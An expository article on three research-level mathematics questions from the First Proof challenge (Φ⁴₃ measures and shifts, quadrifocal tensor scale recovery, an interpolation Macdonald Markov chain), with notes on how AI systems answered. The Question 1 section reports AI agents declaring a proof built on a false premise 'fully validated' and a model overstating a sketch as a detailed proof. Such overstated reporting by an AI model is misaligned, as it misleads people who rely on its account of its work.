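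Counting powers shows roughly where the change happens. In dimension d > 2, the covariance of the free field at nearby points x and y is about |x − y|^(−(d−2)). If the Φ⁴ measure has a density with respect to the free field, that density should be exp(−¼∫Φ⁴), once the diverging parts of Φ⁴ are removed. The variance of this integral involves the fourth power of the covariance, |x − y|^(−4(d−2)), which is integrable near x = y only if 4(d − 2) < d, or d < 8/3.

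A shift is less demanding. If we compare the weights of Φ + ψ and Φ, the fourth powers cancel:

(Φ + ψ)⁴ − Φ⁴ = 4ψΦ³ + 6ψ²Φ² + 4ψ³Φ + ψ⁴.

The highest remaining power is a cube, so the condition is 3(d − 2) < d, which means d < 3. Between 8/3 and 3 dimensions, the Φ⁴ measure should therefore be singular to the free field but still equivalent to its own smooth shifts. Three dimensions is the borderline, where the relevant integral diverges only logarithmically, and question 1 is whether the measure is still equivalent to its smooth shifts there.

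A torus cannot have 8/3 dimensions, but changing the Laplacian can produce the same effect. Hairer and colleagues study a fractional model in which the free field has covariance (1 − Δ)^(−σ/2), with σ = 2 for the ordinary model. They show that the resulting Φ⁴ measure is singular with respect to its free field when d/2 < σ ≤ 3d/4 and has a density with respect to it when 3d/4 < σ ≤ d. Setting σ = 2 in the borderline case σ = 3d/4 gives the threshold d = 8/3. The measure is singular in this borderline case, which makes singularity plausible for shifts in three dimensions but does not prove it.

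Their method uses the evolution equation from stochastic quantisation,

∂ₜu = Δu − u − u³ + Cu + ξ,

where ξ is white noise, a random push that is independent at every point and moment. When u is in its long-run equilibrium, its state at any fixed time is a sample from the Φ⁴₃ measure. One can write u as Z − Y + v:

- Z solves the equation without the cubic term and C, so at each time it is a free field.
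- Y is the response of the same linear equation when the renormalised cube of Z drives it.
- v is the remainder, which is smoother than Y.

The difference between the interacting field u and the free field Z is mostly Y. In three dimensions Y has only about half a derivative, but it would need a full one to belong to the Cameron–Martin space. Hairer and colleagues give the rule of thumb that u and Z have mutually singular measures whenever their difference lies outside that space.

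The Cameron–Martin theorem does not prove this rule, because it concerns fixed shifts, whereas Y and v depend on Z. The rule fails for the KPZ equation, a model of growing surfaces, where the difference lies outside the space but the equilibrium measure is the same as for the linear equation. A constant that diverges for Φ⁴₃ is zero for KPZ, because of a symmetry in the nonlinear term. Any proof therefore has to show that the relevant constant diverges.

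### The tempting argument from densities

A quick argument suggests the correct answer to question 1, that the two measures are mutually singular. Dividing the formal density of the shifted field by that of the original gives an exponent containing the integral of ½ψ²(3Φ² − C). Since C = 3c₁ − 9c₂, this integrand equals (3/2)ψ²(Φ² − c₁) + (9/2)c₂ψ². The first term is well behaved, but c₂ grows like log N, so the supposed density has no limit.

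Hairer and Peroni's solution, published by Abouzaid and colleagues, gives two reasons why this is not a proof. The exponent also contains ψ(Φ³ − CΦ), and Φ³ − CΦ does not converge to a random distribution because its covariance would behave like |x − y|⁻³, which is not integrable in three dimensions. The diverging constant is therefore only one of several badly behaved terms, and they might compensate for one another.

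Measures can also converge to a well-behaved limit when their densities diverge. One example is the probability measure on [0,1] whose density is proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)). As n grows, the logarithm of the density oscillates between roughly −2n and a slowly growing positive number, and does not converge. But the peaks also get closer together, so the probability of any fixed interval tends to its length, which means the measures converge to the uniform measure.

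### The separating event

Hairer and Peroni avoid densities altogether. They find a quantity that one can calculate from a single sample and that behaves differently for the two measures. Let u_N be the part of the field u made of waves up to N, and let

X_N(u) = ∫ψ(u_N³ − 3c₁u_N + 9c₂u_N) dx,

with c₁ and c₂ calculated at the cutoff N. The bracket is the same Φ³ − CΦ that caused trouble in the argument from densities. The separating event is that X_N(u)/(log N)^γ tends to zero as N runs through the powers of 2, for a suitable number γ.

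For the original field, substituting Z − Y + v for u and expanding the cube gives the renormalised cube of Z as the leading term. The average of this term against ψ has mean zero and variance that grows like log N, so its typical size grows like √(log N).

Two other terms diverge. Multiplying the square of Z by −3Y gives −9c₂Z plus a convergent term, and multiplying it by 3v gives −9c₂(v − Y) plus another convergent term. The diverging parts add up to −9c₂(Z − Y + v) = −9c₂u, which the last term in X_N cancels exactly. All the remaining terms have finite limits. If γ is greater than 1/2, dividing by (log N)^γ therefore sends everything to zero, and the event has probability 1.

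Shifting the field from u to u + ψ adds terms in u²ψ, uψ² and ψ³ to the cube. These all converge once the constant 3c₁ has renormalised u², so they tend to zero when divided by (log N)^γ. But the shift also changes the last term of X_N by 9c₂ψ, and nothing cancels this change, because ψ does not come from the equation and has no counterpart in Y or v. The integral of this change against ψ is 9c₂∫ψ², which is positive and grows at least as fast as log N. If γ < 1, its ratio to (log N)^γ tends to infinity, so the event has probability 0 for the shifted field.

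The proof thus works for any γ strictly between 1/2 and 1. As in the sequence of normal variables, a steady drift outgrows random noise, but here the number of doublings of N replaces the number of variables. Suppose, for illustration, that after m doublings the noise has size √m and the drift has size m, and let γ = 3/4. After 10,000 doublings the divisor is 1,000, so dividing by it leaves noise of size 0.1 and drift of size 10. After 100 million doublings, the noise is 0.01 and the drift is 100.

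A single sample also determines the size of the shift exactly. If someone adds tψ to the field for an unknown number t, then X_N divided by 9c₂∫ψ² tends to t, although very slowly.

**The growth of c₂.** It remains to show that c₂ really diverges. Up to constant factors, c₂ is at least the sum over pairs of frequencies a and b, both of size at most N, of

1/(|a|² |b|² (|a|² + |b|² + |a + b|²)),

with 1 added to each squared length to avoid dividing by zero. About R⁶ pairs have both frequencies of size close to R, and each contributes about R⁻⁶. Every doubling of the cutoff therefore adds a similar amount, which makes the sum grow like log N. In fewer than three dimensions there are fewer pairs, and the same sum converges. All the terms are positive, so the kind of cancellation that occurs for KPZ is impossible.

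The result holds for any mass and any nonzero interaction strength. At zero strength, the measure is the free field, and shifting it by a smooth function gives an equivalent measure.

The published proof has a slip in its estimate of the noise. It gives the renormalised cube of Z a variance of order log N in a norm that takes account of every frequency of the cube. The correct order in that norm is (log N)², because the frequencies of the cube, like those of the waves that produce it, range over many scales. With that variance, the noise would not vanish for any γ below 1. But the event uses only the cube's average against the smooth function ψ, which involves few high frequencies, and the estimate is correct for that average. Using a slightly weaker norm also repairs the lemma.

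### From the free field to shifts

The argument closely follows the one Hairer and colleagues used in 2024 to separate interacting fields from free ones. The 2024 event involves a fourth-degree polynomial in the field instead of a cubic one, plus a diverging constant. For the interacting field, the product of Y with the cube of Z cancels that constant. The free field has no Y, so the constant remains. In the borderline case they also divide by (log N)^γ, with γ between 1/2 and 1. For the ordinary Φ⁴₃ measure, which is well past the threshold of 8/3, they apply extra derivatives to the field, then divide by a power of N.

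In 2024 it was enough to know that v is smoother than Y. To cancel the term −9c₂(v − Y) in the new proof, Hairer and Peroni also need to know how the roughest part of v depends on the square of Z. They take this from earlier work on the evolution equation.

Hairer and Peroni's published solution is a simplified version of a result in their longer paper, "Quasi shift invariance of Φ⁴ measures". A measure is quasi-invariant under a shift if the shifted measure is equivalent to it. They do not appear to have posted the paper by early December 2026, and they have not published its full theorem. The title and their remarks about the threshold suggest that the paper also covers Φ⁴ measures on the other side of it, where quasi-invariance should hold.

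Quasi-invariance is useful because it lets one differentiate with respect to the field under an integral. The theory of Dirichlet forms, an older approach to random dynamics, uses quasi-invariance to construct an evolution directly from its equilibrium measure. Mathematicians had tried for decades to apply this approach to Φ⁴₃ and suspected that the obstacle was that the measure is not quasi-invariant under smooth shifts. The theorem confirms this suspicion and rules out the standard way of justifying the construction.

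### A proof sketch on Hairer's homepage

In some of the organisers' tests, the AI system began from the claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field, and correctly deduced from it that smooth shifts give equivalent measures. This argument is valid in two dimensions, but its premise is false in three. The AI agents in Corneli's experiment made the same mistake. Their draft proof starts from absolute continuity with respect to the free field, applies the Cameron–Martin theorem and concludes that the answer is yes. The final summary lists the problem as mathematically closed and fully validated. The checks had compared the steps of the argument with one another and missed the false premise.

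In another test, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro instead cited a note on Hairer's homepage and described it as containing a detailed proof. Hairer says the note has only a very short sketch, with far less detail than a published article would need. Mathematicians do not accept a result based on such a note alone, and the prompt required an answer that met the standards of the published literature.

The note is almost certainly "Φ⁴₃ is orthogonal to GFF" (GFF stands for Gaussian free field). It was easy to find because Hairer and colleagues credit it in the first sentence of their 2024 abstract, date it to 2017 and give its web address in their references.

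The First Proof paper stated that the answers had "never appeared on the internet, in talks, or in any public forum". This is true of question 1 only if "answer" means a complete proof, because the conclusion and an outline of the argument were online. The 2024 paper also contained a worked example of the technique. The question could still pass the organisers' screening because Hairer already knew about the note.

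Wolz and Althöfer (2026) released a human-readable proof based on the note, *Rigorous Proof of Mutual Singularity for the Φ⁴₃ Measure*, four days before the organisers released theirs. They use the note's theorem that a renormalised cubic quantity, divided by a power of the logarithm, tends to zero for the original field. They then add ψ, expand the cube and find the same diverging term as Hairer and Peroni. Their exponent corresponds to γ = 3/4. They do not say whether they used AI.

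Their argument takes about two pages, and nearly all the difficulty is in the theorem they cite. The argument is not a complete proof by the standard Hairer applied to ChatGPT, because the note only sketches that theorem. But it shows that a reader had to add little to the note to answer the question. So a correct solution from a system that could search the internet is weaker evidence of mathematical invention than it would be for a question with no such note.

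## Question 9: recovering scale factors from four-camera tensors (Joe Kileel)

Software can build a three-dimensional model of a scene from ordinary photographs. One approach measures how the cameras in small groups relate to one another, but each measurement has an unknown scale factor. Joe Kileel of the University of Texas at Austin asked whether polynomial equations can detect when the factors for groups of four cameras are consistent. Kileel proved with Daniel Miao and Gilad Lerman of the University of Minnesota that equations of degree 5 can do this, however many cameras there are.

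The question itself did not mention cameras. It described only 3 × 4 matrices and determinants formed from their rows.

### Cameras as matrices

A camera's 3 × 4 matrix determines where a point (X, Y, Z) appears in the image. Multiplying the vector (X, Y, Z, 1) by this matrix gives three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third gives the image position. The simplest camera matrix has rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). It sends the point (2, 4, 2) to the image position (1, 2). The point (1, 2, 1) is on the same line of sight and appears at the same position, so a single image does not determine depth.

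The matrix combines the camera's location, its orientation and internal settings such as focal length. Multiplying the whole matrix by 3 doesn't change the image, because the division cancels the 3.

Suppose four cameras photograph the same point, and we draw a line through its image in each photograph. Each line, together with the centre of its camera, determines a plane in space. All four planes contain the original point, so the 4 × 4 determinant of their coefficients is zero. Expanding it gives 81 terms, and the coefficient of each term is a determinant made from one row of each camera matrix. These 81 coefficients form a 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 tensor Q, the quadrifocal tensor of the four cameras.

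Even when the cameras are unknown, software can estimate Q from points identified in all four images, because each choice of lines gives a linear equation for the coefficients. Six points are enough. But any multiple of a solution Q also satisfies the equations, so the scale factor remains unknown.

### From three cameras to four

Each tensor relates only four cameras, but a reconstruction needs all of them in one coordinate system. Ten images contain 210 groups of four, each with its own unknown scale factor. Synchronisation means finding individual states from measurements that compare them, like setting many clocks from the time differences between pairs.

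Most synchronisation methods compare cameras in pairs. A pair of images gives the direction from one camera to the other but not the distance. According to *Going Beyond Pairs* (Miao, Lerman and Kileel, 2026), pairwise methods may also fail when the cameras are nearly in a line or the scene has too few distinctive points.

Three images also give the ratios between distances. *Tensor-Based Synchronization and the Low-Rankness of the Block Trifocal Tensor* (Miao, Lerman and Kileel, 2024) develops a method that works directly on the tensors of camera triples. It stacks these tensors into one large tensor and finds that its flattenings have ranks of at most 6, 4 and 4 when the scale factors are right. Conversely, Theorem 2 shows that for four or more generic cameras, if the rescaled tensor has these ranks, the factors must have the form λ_ijk = α_i β_j γ_k, except where i, j and k are all equal.

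They named four-camera tensors as something to explore next, and question 9 is the four-index version of Theorem 2.

### The three conditions

Take n camera matrices, with n at least 5, and form the tensor Q^(αβγδ) for every choice of four cameras, allowing repeats. Multiply each tensor by a number λ_αβγδ, which is nonzero unless all four cameras are the same. (In that case the tensor is zero anyway, because a camera has only three rows and the determinant must repeat one.) Kileel asked for a list of polynomials, F, in the entries of the rescaled tensors, with these properties:

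1. F does not depend on the cameras.
2. The degrees of the polynomials do not depend on n.
3. The polynomials are all zero exactly when λ_αβγδ = u_α v_β w_γ x_δ for some nonzero numbers u, v, w and x, wherever the four indices are not all equal.

The first condition makes the test useful because we are trying to find the cameras. If we already knew them, we could calculate every Q and obtain the factors by division. The second condition keeps the equations from becoming more complicated as the number of images grows, although the number of equations may grow too.

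The third condition must allow some freedom in λ, because multiplying each camera matrix by a number s_α changes no image but multiplies Q^(αβγδ) by s_α s_β s_γ s_δ. The condition allows four separate lists of numbers instead of a single list, but one can still recover each camera up to its own scale and a change of coordinates common to all the cameras.

The question also assumes that the cameras are Zariski-generic. This excludes only cameras that satisfy a certain nonzero polynomial equation, and randomly chosen cameras satisfy it with probability 0.

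### Why the flattenings have rank four

Kileel's F consists of all the 5 × 5 minors of four matrices. These matrices are the four flattenings of the 3n × 3n × 3n × 3n tensor formed by stacking the tensors Q^(αβγδ). Each index of this tensor specifies a camera and one of its rows.

The minors vanish because the large tensor has a Tucker decomposition, which expresses a tensor as a small core tensor multiplied by a matrix along each index. (The CP decomposition from question 10 is the case where the core is zero unless all its indices are equal.)

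A smaller example uses 2 × 2 determinants. Let A be a matrix with two columns and any number of rows. The determinants of all pairs of rows form the matrix ACAᵀ, where C has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix has rank at most 2, because A has only two columns.

For question 9, A is the 3n × 4 matrix formed by stacking all the camera matrices. The core is a 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 tensor. Its entry is 1 or −1 when the four indices are all different, with the sign given by the determinant formula, and 0 otherwise, so only 24 of its 256 entries are nonzero. Since A has four columns, each flattening has rank at most 4. Unless all the cameras have the same centre, every flattening has rank exactly 4, and the multilinear rank, which lists these ranks, is (4, 4, 4, 4).

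With five cameras, each flattening is a 15 × 3,375 matrix, which could have rank 15 but has rank 4. With 100 cameras, it has 300 rows and 27 million columns but still has rank 4. The 5 × 5 minors therefore vanish for any number of cameras, and their degree is always 5. Even five cameras give more than 10¹⁹ of these minors, so practical methods work with the rank instead.

### How the minors force the product form

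The simplest case of the idea is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, which has rank 1. If we multiply its entries by nonzero factors λ_ij, the rank stays 1 only if λ₁₁λ₂₂ = λ₁₂λ₂₁, which means λ_ij = u_i v_j for some u and v. Question 9 requires a similar result for the camera tensors, whose own entries also affect the minors.

One direction has a short proof. If λ has the product form, rescaling the tensors only multiplies the rows and columns of each flattening by nonzero numbers. This cannot change the rank, so all the minors remain zero.

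For the other direction, suppose all the minors are zero. In the solution that Abouzaid and colleagues published, Kileel and his co-workers first divide λ by a suitable product, so that λ = 1 whenever exactly three of its indices are 1. They then prove that a single number c determines the other factors:

- λ = c if exactly two indices are 1
- λ = c² if exactly one index is 1
- λ = c³ if no index is 1 and the four are not all equal

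These values have the product form, with u = v = w = (1, c, …, c) and x = (1/c, 1, …, 1).

To show that the factors with two 1s are equal, they select a 5 × 5 submatrix of a flattening, with three rows from camera 1 and two from another camera α. They choose its columns so that only two unknown factors appear, a = λ_αα11 and b = λ_α1β1. In the last two rows, a multiplies the entries of the first column and b multiplies all the others.

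Each term of the determinant contains one entry from each of these two rows, so the determinant is a combination of ab and b². If a and b were equal, it would be b² times a minor of the original tensor, which is zero. The determinant must therefore be

s × b(b − a),

where s depends only on the cameras. We assumed that the determinant is zero, and b is not zero. If s is not zero either, then a = b.

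The last step is to show that s is nonzero for generic cameras. Since s is a polynomial in the entries of the camera matrices, one example where it is nonzero is enough, because the zero polynomial would give zero for every choice. Kileel and his co-workers use a computer to evaluate the determinant for random matrices. A nonzero result is a valid proof as long as rounding errors cannot account for it.

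One can also check this by hand. Let β = α, let camera 1 be the simplest camera from earlier, and let camera α have rows (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The submatrix then has these rows:

- (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
- (0, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- (0, −b, 0, −b, 0)
- (−a, 0, b, 0, −b)

Its determinant is b² − ab = b(b − a), so s = 1.

Reordering the four indices gives the same result for every position of the 1s. Two similar submatrices give the other two values. Their determinants are proportional to c(c² − λ) and c(c³ − λ), where λ is the next unknown factor. The two cameras in the example are also enough to show that the polynomials multiplying these expressions are nonzero.

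When b = 0, the last two rows are linearly dependent, as the rest of the argument requires. The published proof calls them independent, which is a small slip.

### Use in reconstruction

The theorem is part of a larger paper, which Kileel's solution did not mention. Miao, Lerman and Kileel (2026) give it as Theorem 3.4 of *QuadSync*, with almost the same proof. They posted the paper in February, the same month as the First Proof questions, and published it at the computer-vision conference CVPR.

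An algorithm can use the theorem by searching for scale factors that reduce the rank of each flattening to 4. If the data are complete and exact, any nonzero factors that do this are correct up to the harmless product. After this rescaling, the leading four singular vectors of a flattening span the same four-dimensional space as its columns, which gives all the cameras at once.

Real data contain errors, and many groups of four images have too few points in common to estimate a tensor. The QuadSync algorithm therefore looks for scale factors and cameras that bring the available tensors as close as possible to the Tucker form. It adds up the sizes of the errors without squaring them, so a few bad measurements have less influence. The theorem does not guarantee that this search finds the best answer.

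Miao and colleagues tested QuadSync and a variant that also uses pairs and triples on 17 sets of images. On 11 sets, their methods located the cameras best or nearly best of those compared. In most of the sets where their methods did poorly, fewer than 30% of the four-camera tensors were available.

These tests do not show how well the method would work with tensors measured directly from four images. Practical ways to measure tensors this way are lacking, so Miao and colleagues calculated each one from estimates for groups of three cameras, which introduced extra errors.

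Using four cameras helps most clearly when the images are taken along a line, for example from a car on a straight road. The corresponding ranks for pairs and triples fall when all the cameras are in a line, and methods based on them need extra steps, but the four-camera rank stays at 4. QuadSync recovered the cameras for a nearly straight sequence that, according to the paper, pairwise measurements could not reconstruct.

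The main disadvantage is the size of the full tensor, which has 81n⁴ entries, or 8.1 billion for 100 images. Random sampling can reduce the computation because the rank is so low. In a test with 13 images, using 30 of the 59,319 columns in each update gave similar accuracy in much less time. Miao and colleagues still expect large collections to require splitting the images into groups and combining the results.

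Most practical systems use other methods. According to *Trifocal Tensors in Three-View Geometry* (September 2026), the dominant ones are now learned matching of image points and bundle adjustment, which refines all the cameras and scene points together to fit the images. The paper still describes three-camera tensors as important for theory, calibration and checking results.

### A correct AI proof and the head start

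The best answer in the organisers' tests was essentially correct. The system produced it under the prompt that discouraged internet use. The answer gave the same polynomials as Kileel, the 5 × 5 minors of the four flattenings, but proved the third property differently, using a torus action on a Grassmannian.

A Grassmannian is the set of all subspaces of a given dimension in a larger space. The four columns of the stacked camera matrix A span a four-dimensional subspace V of a 3n-dimensional space. The torus here is the group of independent rescalings of the cameras, with one nonzero number for each camera. Multiplying every camera by the same number leaves V unchanged, and for generic cameras no other rescaling does. In the AI proof's terms, the stabiliser of a generic point is one-dimensional.

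The four-camera case gives a check on this. The Grassmannian of four-dimensional subspaces of a 12-dimensional space has dimension 32. The torus has dimension 4, but one of its dimensions has no effect, so dividing by the torus leaves 32 − 3 = 29 dimensions. *The Quadrifocal Variety* (2015) gives the same dimension for the set of quadrifocal tensors.

An argument of this type can be short. For any fixed choice of the last three cameras β, γ and δ, not all the same, the corresponding columns of the original flattening span V. After rescaling, they span a copy of V in which the coordinates for each camera α are multiplied by λ_αβγδ. If the rescaled flattening has rank 4, every choice of β, γ and δ must give the same copy. The lists of factors for two choices can then differ only by an overall multiple, since no other rescaling preserves V. So λ_αβγδ is a number depending on α times a number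 depending on the other three indices. Repeating this for the other positions leads to the product form, with some extra care where indices coincide. Kileel found the AI system's version of this last stage "somewhat fidgety".

Other runs gave the opposite answer and claimed that no such polynomials exist. Kileel thought they had become confused about the set-up partway through.

The 2024 paper contains the three-camera theorem, the Tucker decomposition behind it and a proof that uses selected minors, so much of the remaining work was to adapt these to four indices. It does not contain the four-camera result itself, so the question met the organisers' first condition. The question does not mention cameras, which partly hides its connection to the paper, but the AI agents in Corneli's experiment still identified the determinants as quadrifocal tensors and explained the product form as the freedom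 to rescale cameras.

Kileel said that a system that found and understood the 2024 paper would have a "warm-start". The successful run may have used the right condition, low rank, because the model had been trained on the paper. But its proof did more than add another index to the 2024 argument.

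## Question 3: a Markov chain for interpolation Macdonald polynomials (Lauren Williams)

When particles hop randomly round a ring, certain polynomials from algebra give the long-run frequency of each arrangement. Lauren Williams asked whether there is a natural random process whose long-run frequencies are given by a more complicated family, the interpolation Macdonald polynomials. Williams and Houcine Ben Dali, both at Harvard, proved that there is by inventing a new rule for how the particles hop.

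### Long-run frequencies on a ring

A probability distribution over the states of a Markov chain is stationary if one step of the chain leaves it unchanged. A chain with finitely many states that can get from any state to any other has exactly one stationary distribution. It gives the long-run fraction of time the chain spends in each state.

The best-known model of this kind is the asymmetric simple exclusion process (ASEP), which dates from the late 1960s. In the version with several species, each site on a ring has a label, which is 0 if the site is empty and positive if it holds a particle. At each step, the process picks two neighbouring sites at random. If the larger label is on the right, the two labels swap. If it is on the left, they swap with probability t, a fixed number between 0 and 1.

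On a ring of three sites with labels 2, 1 and 0, the labels can go round in the order 2, 1, 0 or 2, 0, 1, and every swap changes one order into the other. When t = 1/2, a step causes a swap with probability 2/3 from the first order and 5/6 from the second, so the chain spends 5/9 of its time in the first order. Each order starts at each of the three sites equally often, so the arrangement (2,1,0) has frequency 5/27 and (2,0,1) has frequency 4/27.

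### Macdonald and ASEP polynomials

Ian Macdonald introduced his polynomials in the late 1980s. They are symmetric, which means that swapping two of the variables x₁, …, xₙ changes nothing. There is one polynomial P_λ for each partition λ, a list of whole numbers in decreasing order, and its coefficients depend on two parameters, q and t. Several older families are special cases. For λ = (2,1,0), the polynomial is the sum of the six terms of the form xᵢ²xⱼ plus c·x₁x₂x₃, where

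c = (1 − t)(2 + q + t + 2qt)/(1 − qt²).

When q = 1, c is 3 for every t, and the polynomial factorises as (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

In 2015 Luigi Cantini, Jan de Gier and Michael Wheeler connected these polynomials to the ASEP. They wrote P_λ as a sum of ASEP polynomials F_η, one for each arrangement η of the labels in λ. If q and all the x's are 1, then F_η/P_λ is the long-run frequency of η. For example, when q = 1,

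F₍₂,₁,₀₎ = x₁x₂(x₁ + x₃/(1 + t)).

With t = 1/2 and every x equal to 1, this is 5/3, while P_λ is 9. The ratio is 5/27, as before.

Corteel, Mandelshtam and Williams (2018), in *From multiline queues to Macdonald polynomials via the exclusion process*, showed how to calculate F_η by summing over diagrams called multiline queues. A multiline queue is a stack of rows of balls, with strands joining balls to balls in the row below. A strand goes straight down or to the right, and it can wrap round from the last column to the first. Each ball in column i contributes a factor xᵢ, and each strand that moves sideways contributes a factor in q and t. A queue's weight is the product of these factors, and F_η is the sum of the weights of all queues with bottom row η. For η = (0,2) there are only two queues, and their weights add up to x₂² + x₁x₂(1 − t)/(1 − qt).

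### A process with a different rate at each site

Setting every x to 1 loses most of the information in the polynomials. In *The inhomogeneous t-PushTASEP and Macdonald polynomials at q=1* (2024), Ayyer, Martin and Williams looked for a process whose frequencies involve all the x's. Giving the ASEP a different rate at each site does not seem to give good formulas, so they used a related process, the t-PushTASEP, in which particles move in only one direction.

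Each site j has a bell that rings at rate 1/xⱼ. When it rings, the particle there starts moving clockwise. Each time the particle reaches a site that is empty or has a weaker label, it stops there with probability 1 − t and otherwise moves on, going round the ring again if necessary. If it displaces another particle, that particle starts moving in the same way. This continues until a particle lands on an empty site.

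Ayyer and colleagues proved that the frequency of η in this process is F_η/P_λ at q = 1, for any positive x's. If all the particles have the same label, the frequency is proportional to the product of the x's at the occupied sites. This makes sense because a site with a large x has a bell that rarely rings, so a particle stays there longer. A companion paper, *The inhomogeneous multispecies PushTASEP* (2023), gives a different proof for t = 0, using a Markov chain on the diagrams.

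### What interpolation adds

All the terms of an ordinary Macdonald polynomial P_λ have the same degree. Around 1996 Friedrich Knop and Siddhartha Sahi introduced the interpolation Macdonald polynomial P*_λ, which adds terms of lower degree to P_λ. These terms are determined by requiring P*_λ to be zero at certain points. Each partition ν gives one point, whose coordinates are products of powers of q and t. P*_λ must be zero at the point for every ν other than λ whose entries sum to no more than those of λ.

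For λ = (1,0), the only such partition is (0,0), and its point is (1/t, 1). The ordinary polynomial is x₁ + x₂, so the interpolation polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − 1/t − 1.

*A combinatorial formula for Interpolation Macdonald polynomials* (Ben Dali and Williams, 2025) defines interpolation ASEP polynomials F*_η, which sum to P*_λ and also satisfy vanishing conditions. For λ = (1,0), the polynomials are x₁ − 1/t for the arrangement η = (1,0) and x₂ − 1 for η = (0,1).

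The same paper extends multiline queues to these polynomials by adding a row of signed balls above each ordinary row. A positive ball in column i contributes xᵢ. Negative balls produce the lower-degree terms because they contribute factors without x. For η = (0,2), this increases the number of diagrams from two to 15.

Question 3 is whether some nontrivial Markov chain has F*_η/P*_λ at q = 1 as its stationary distribution. Williams assumed that the labels are all different and include 0 but not 1.

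### The bell, the push and the second pass

Ben Dali and Williams (2026), in *A probabilistic interpretation for interpolation Macdonald polynomials*, call their chain the interpolation t-Push TASEP. On a ring of n sites, each step has three stages:

1. One bell rings. The probability that it is the bell at site j is proportional to a product with one factor for each other site k. The factor is xₖ − 1/tⁿ⁻² if k comes before j and xₖ − 1/tⁿ⁻¹ if it comes after.
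2. The particle at site j sets off and pushes others round the ring, exactly as in the t-Push TASEP. This leaves site j empty. If the site was already empty, nothing moves.
3. The 0 at site j goes to site 1 and travels through the sites before j in order. At site k it displaces the label there with probability pₖ if that label is at least as strong as the traveller, and qₖ if it is weaker. A displaced label travels on under the same rule. Whichever label is travelling at the end settles at site j.

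The probabilities in the third stage are

pₖ = (1 − t)/(tⁿ⁻¹(xₖ − 1/tⁿ⁻²)) and qₖ = (1 − t)xₖ/(xₖ − 1/tⁿ⁻²).

They lie between 0 and 1 if 0 < t < 1 and every xₖ is greater than 1/tⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose a ring of four sites has the arrangement (3,0,4,2), with t = 1/2 and every x equal to 12. The four bells ring with probabilities 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. If the third one rings, the 4 moves around the ring, reaching the 2, the 3 and the empty site in turn, and settles at these places with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 respectively. If it displaces the 3, the 3 then moves to the empty site next to it with probability 2/3, which gives the arrangement (4,3,0,2).

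In the second pass, the 0 goes to site 1 and displaces the 4 with probability p₁ = 1/2. The 4 then reaches the 3 at site 2 and passes it with probability 1 − q₂ = 1/4. It settles at site 3, and the step ends with (0,3,4,2). Given that the third bell has rung, this sequence of moves has probability 2/7 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/42.

During the push, only a stronger label can displace a weaker one. In the second pass, a weaker label can also displace a stronger one, and nothing moves past site j. Because this pass starts at site 1, that site has a different role from the others. The polynomials also depend on position, even when the x's are equal. With t = 1/2 and x₁ = x₂ = 4, the polynomials for (1,0) and (0,1) are 2 and 3. In the ordinary process, two sites with equal x's would be equally likely to hold the particle.

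If all the x's are very large, pₖ is close to zero, so the travelling 0 almost always returns to site j without displacing anything. The chain then behaves like the ordinary t-Push TASEP.

### The smallest case

Let λ = (2,0), so the ring has two sites and one particle. At q = 1 the polynomials are

F*₍₂,₀₎ = (x₁ − 1/t)(x₁ + x₂ − 1/t − 1) and F*₍₀,₂₎ = (x₂ − 1)(x₁ + x₂ − 1/t − 1).

The common factor cancels, so the frequencies are proportional to x₁ − 1/t and x₂ − 1. With t = 1/2, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, these weights are 1 and 3, so the chain should spend 1/4 of its time in (2,0) and 3/4 in (0,2).

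For these values, each bell rings with probability 1/2, and p₁ = 1/2. Starting from (2,0):

- If bell 1 rings, the particle moves to site 2. There are no sites before site 1, so the second pass does nothing, and the result is (0,2).
- If bell 2 rings, the push does nothing because site 2 is empty. In the second pass, the 0 swaps with the particle with probability 1/2.

The chain therefore moves from (2,0) to (0,2) with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. From (0,2), bell 1 changes nothing. Bell 2 sends the particle to site 1, but the second pass sends it back with probability 1/2, so the chain moves to (2,0) with probability 1/4.

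In the proposed distribution, the probability of being in (2,0) and moving to (0,2) is 1/4 × 3/4, and the probability of being in (0,2) and moving to (2,0) is 3/4 × 1/4. These are equal, so the distribution is stationary.

### The proof by two-line queues

Ben Dali and Williams have to show that, for each arrangement ν, F*_ν equals the sum, over all arrangements η, of F*_η times the probability that one step of the chain turns η into ν. They do this by matching each step with two layers of a signed multiline queue.

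The first layer, a two-line queue, describes the push. Its upper row shows the arrangement before the push, and its lower row shows the arrangement after it. The strands show which particles moved. If a particle passes s of the m weaker labels before it settles, its strand has weight tˢ/(1 + t + … + tᵐ⁻¹) at q = 1, which is the probability of that move. Ayyer and colleagues had already proved this part.

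The second layer has signed balls and describes the second pass. Negative weights cannot be probabilities, so Ben Dali and Williams first add the weights of diagrams that differ only in their signs. For example, a ball that stays in column k can have either sign, and its two weights add to xₖ − 1/tⁿ⁻¹, which is positive for the permitted x's. Let E be the sum of the n products that determine the bell probabilities. Dividing the combined weight of the layer by E gives the probability that bell j rings times the probability of the second pass.

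Removing these two layers from the bottom of a larger diagram leaves a smaller one in which every positive label is lower by 1. The 2025 formula therefore gives F*_ν as a sum over η of the weight of the two layers times F*_η⁻, where η⁻ is η with its positive labels lowered by 1.

The last step uses the identity F*_η = E·F*_η⁻, which holds at q = 1. In the two-site case, E is x₁ + x₂ − 1/t − 1, the common factor of the two polynomials. Substituting F*_η/E for F*_η⁻ in the formula gives the required equation.

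The identity explains why Williams excluded the label 1 from the question, since lowering a 1 would create a second 0. Requiring the labels to be distinct also simplifies the proof, because then at most one diagram fits any pair of rows.

### The theorem for every partition

Ben Dali and Williams remove both restrictions in their full paper, dated 17 February 2026. The chain depends only on the order of the labels, so merging neighbouring labels doesn't change how the particles move. For instance, treating the 3 and the 2 as the same label turns the chain for (3,2,0) into the chain for (1,1,0). The polynomials obey a corresponding rule at q = 1, which extends the theorem to all partitions.

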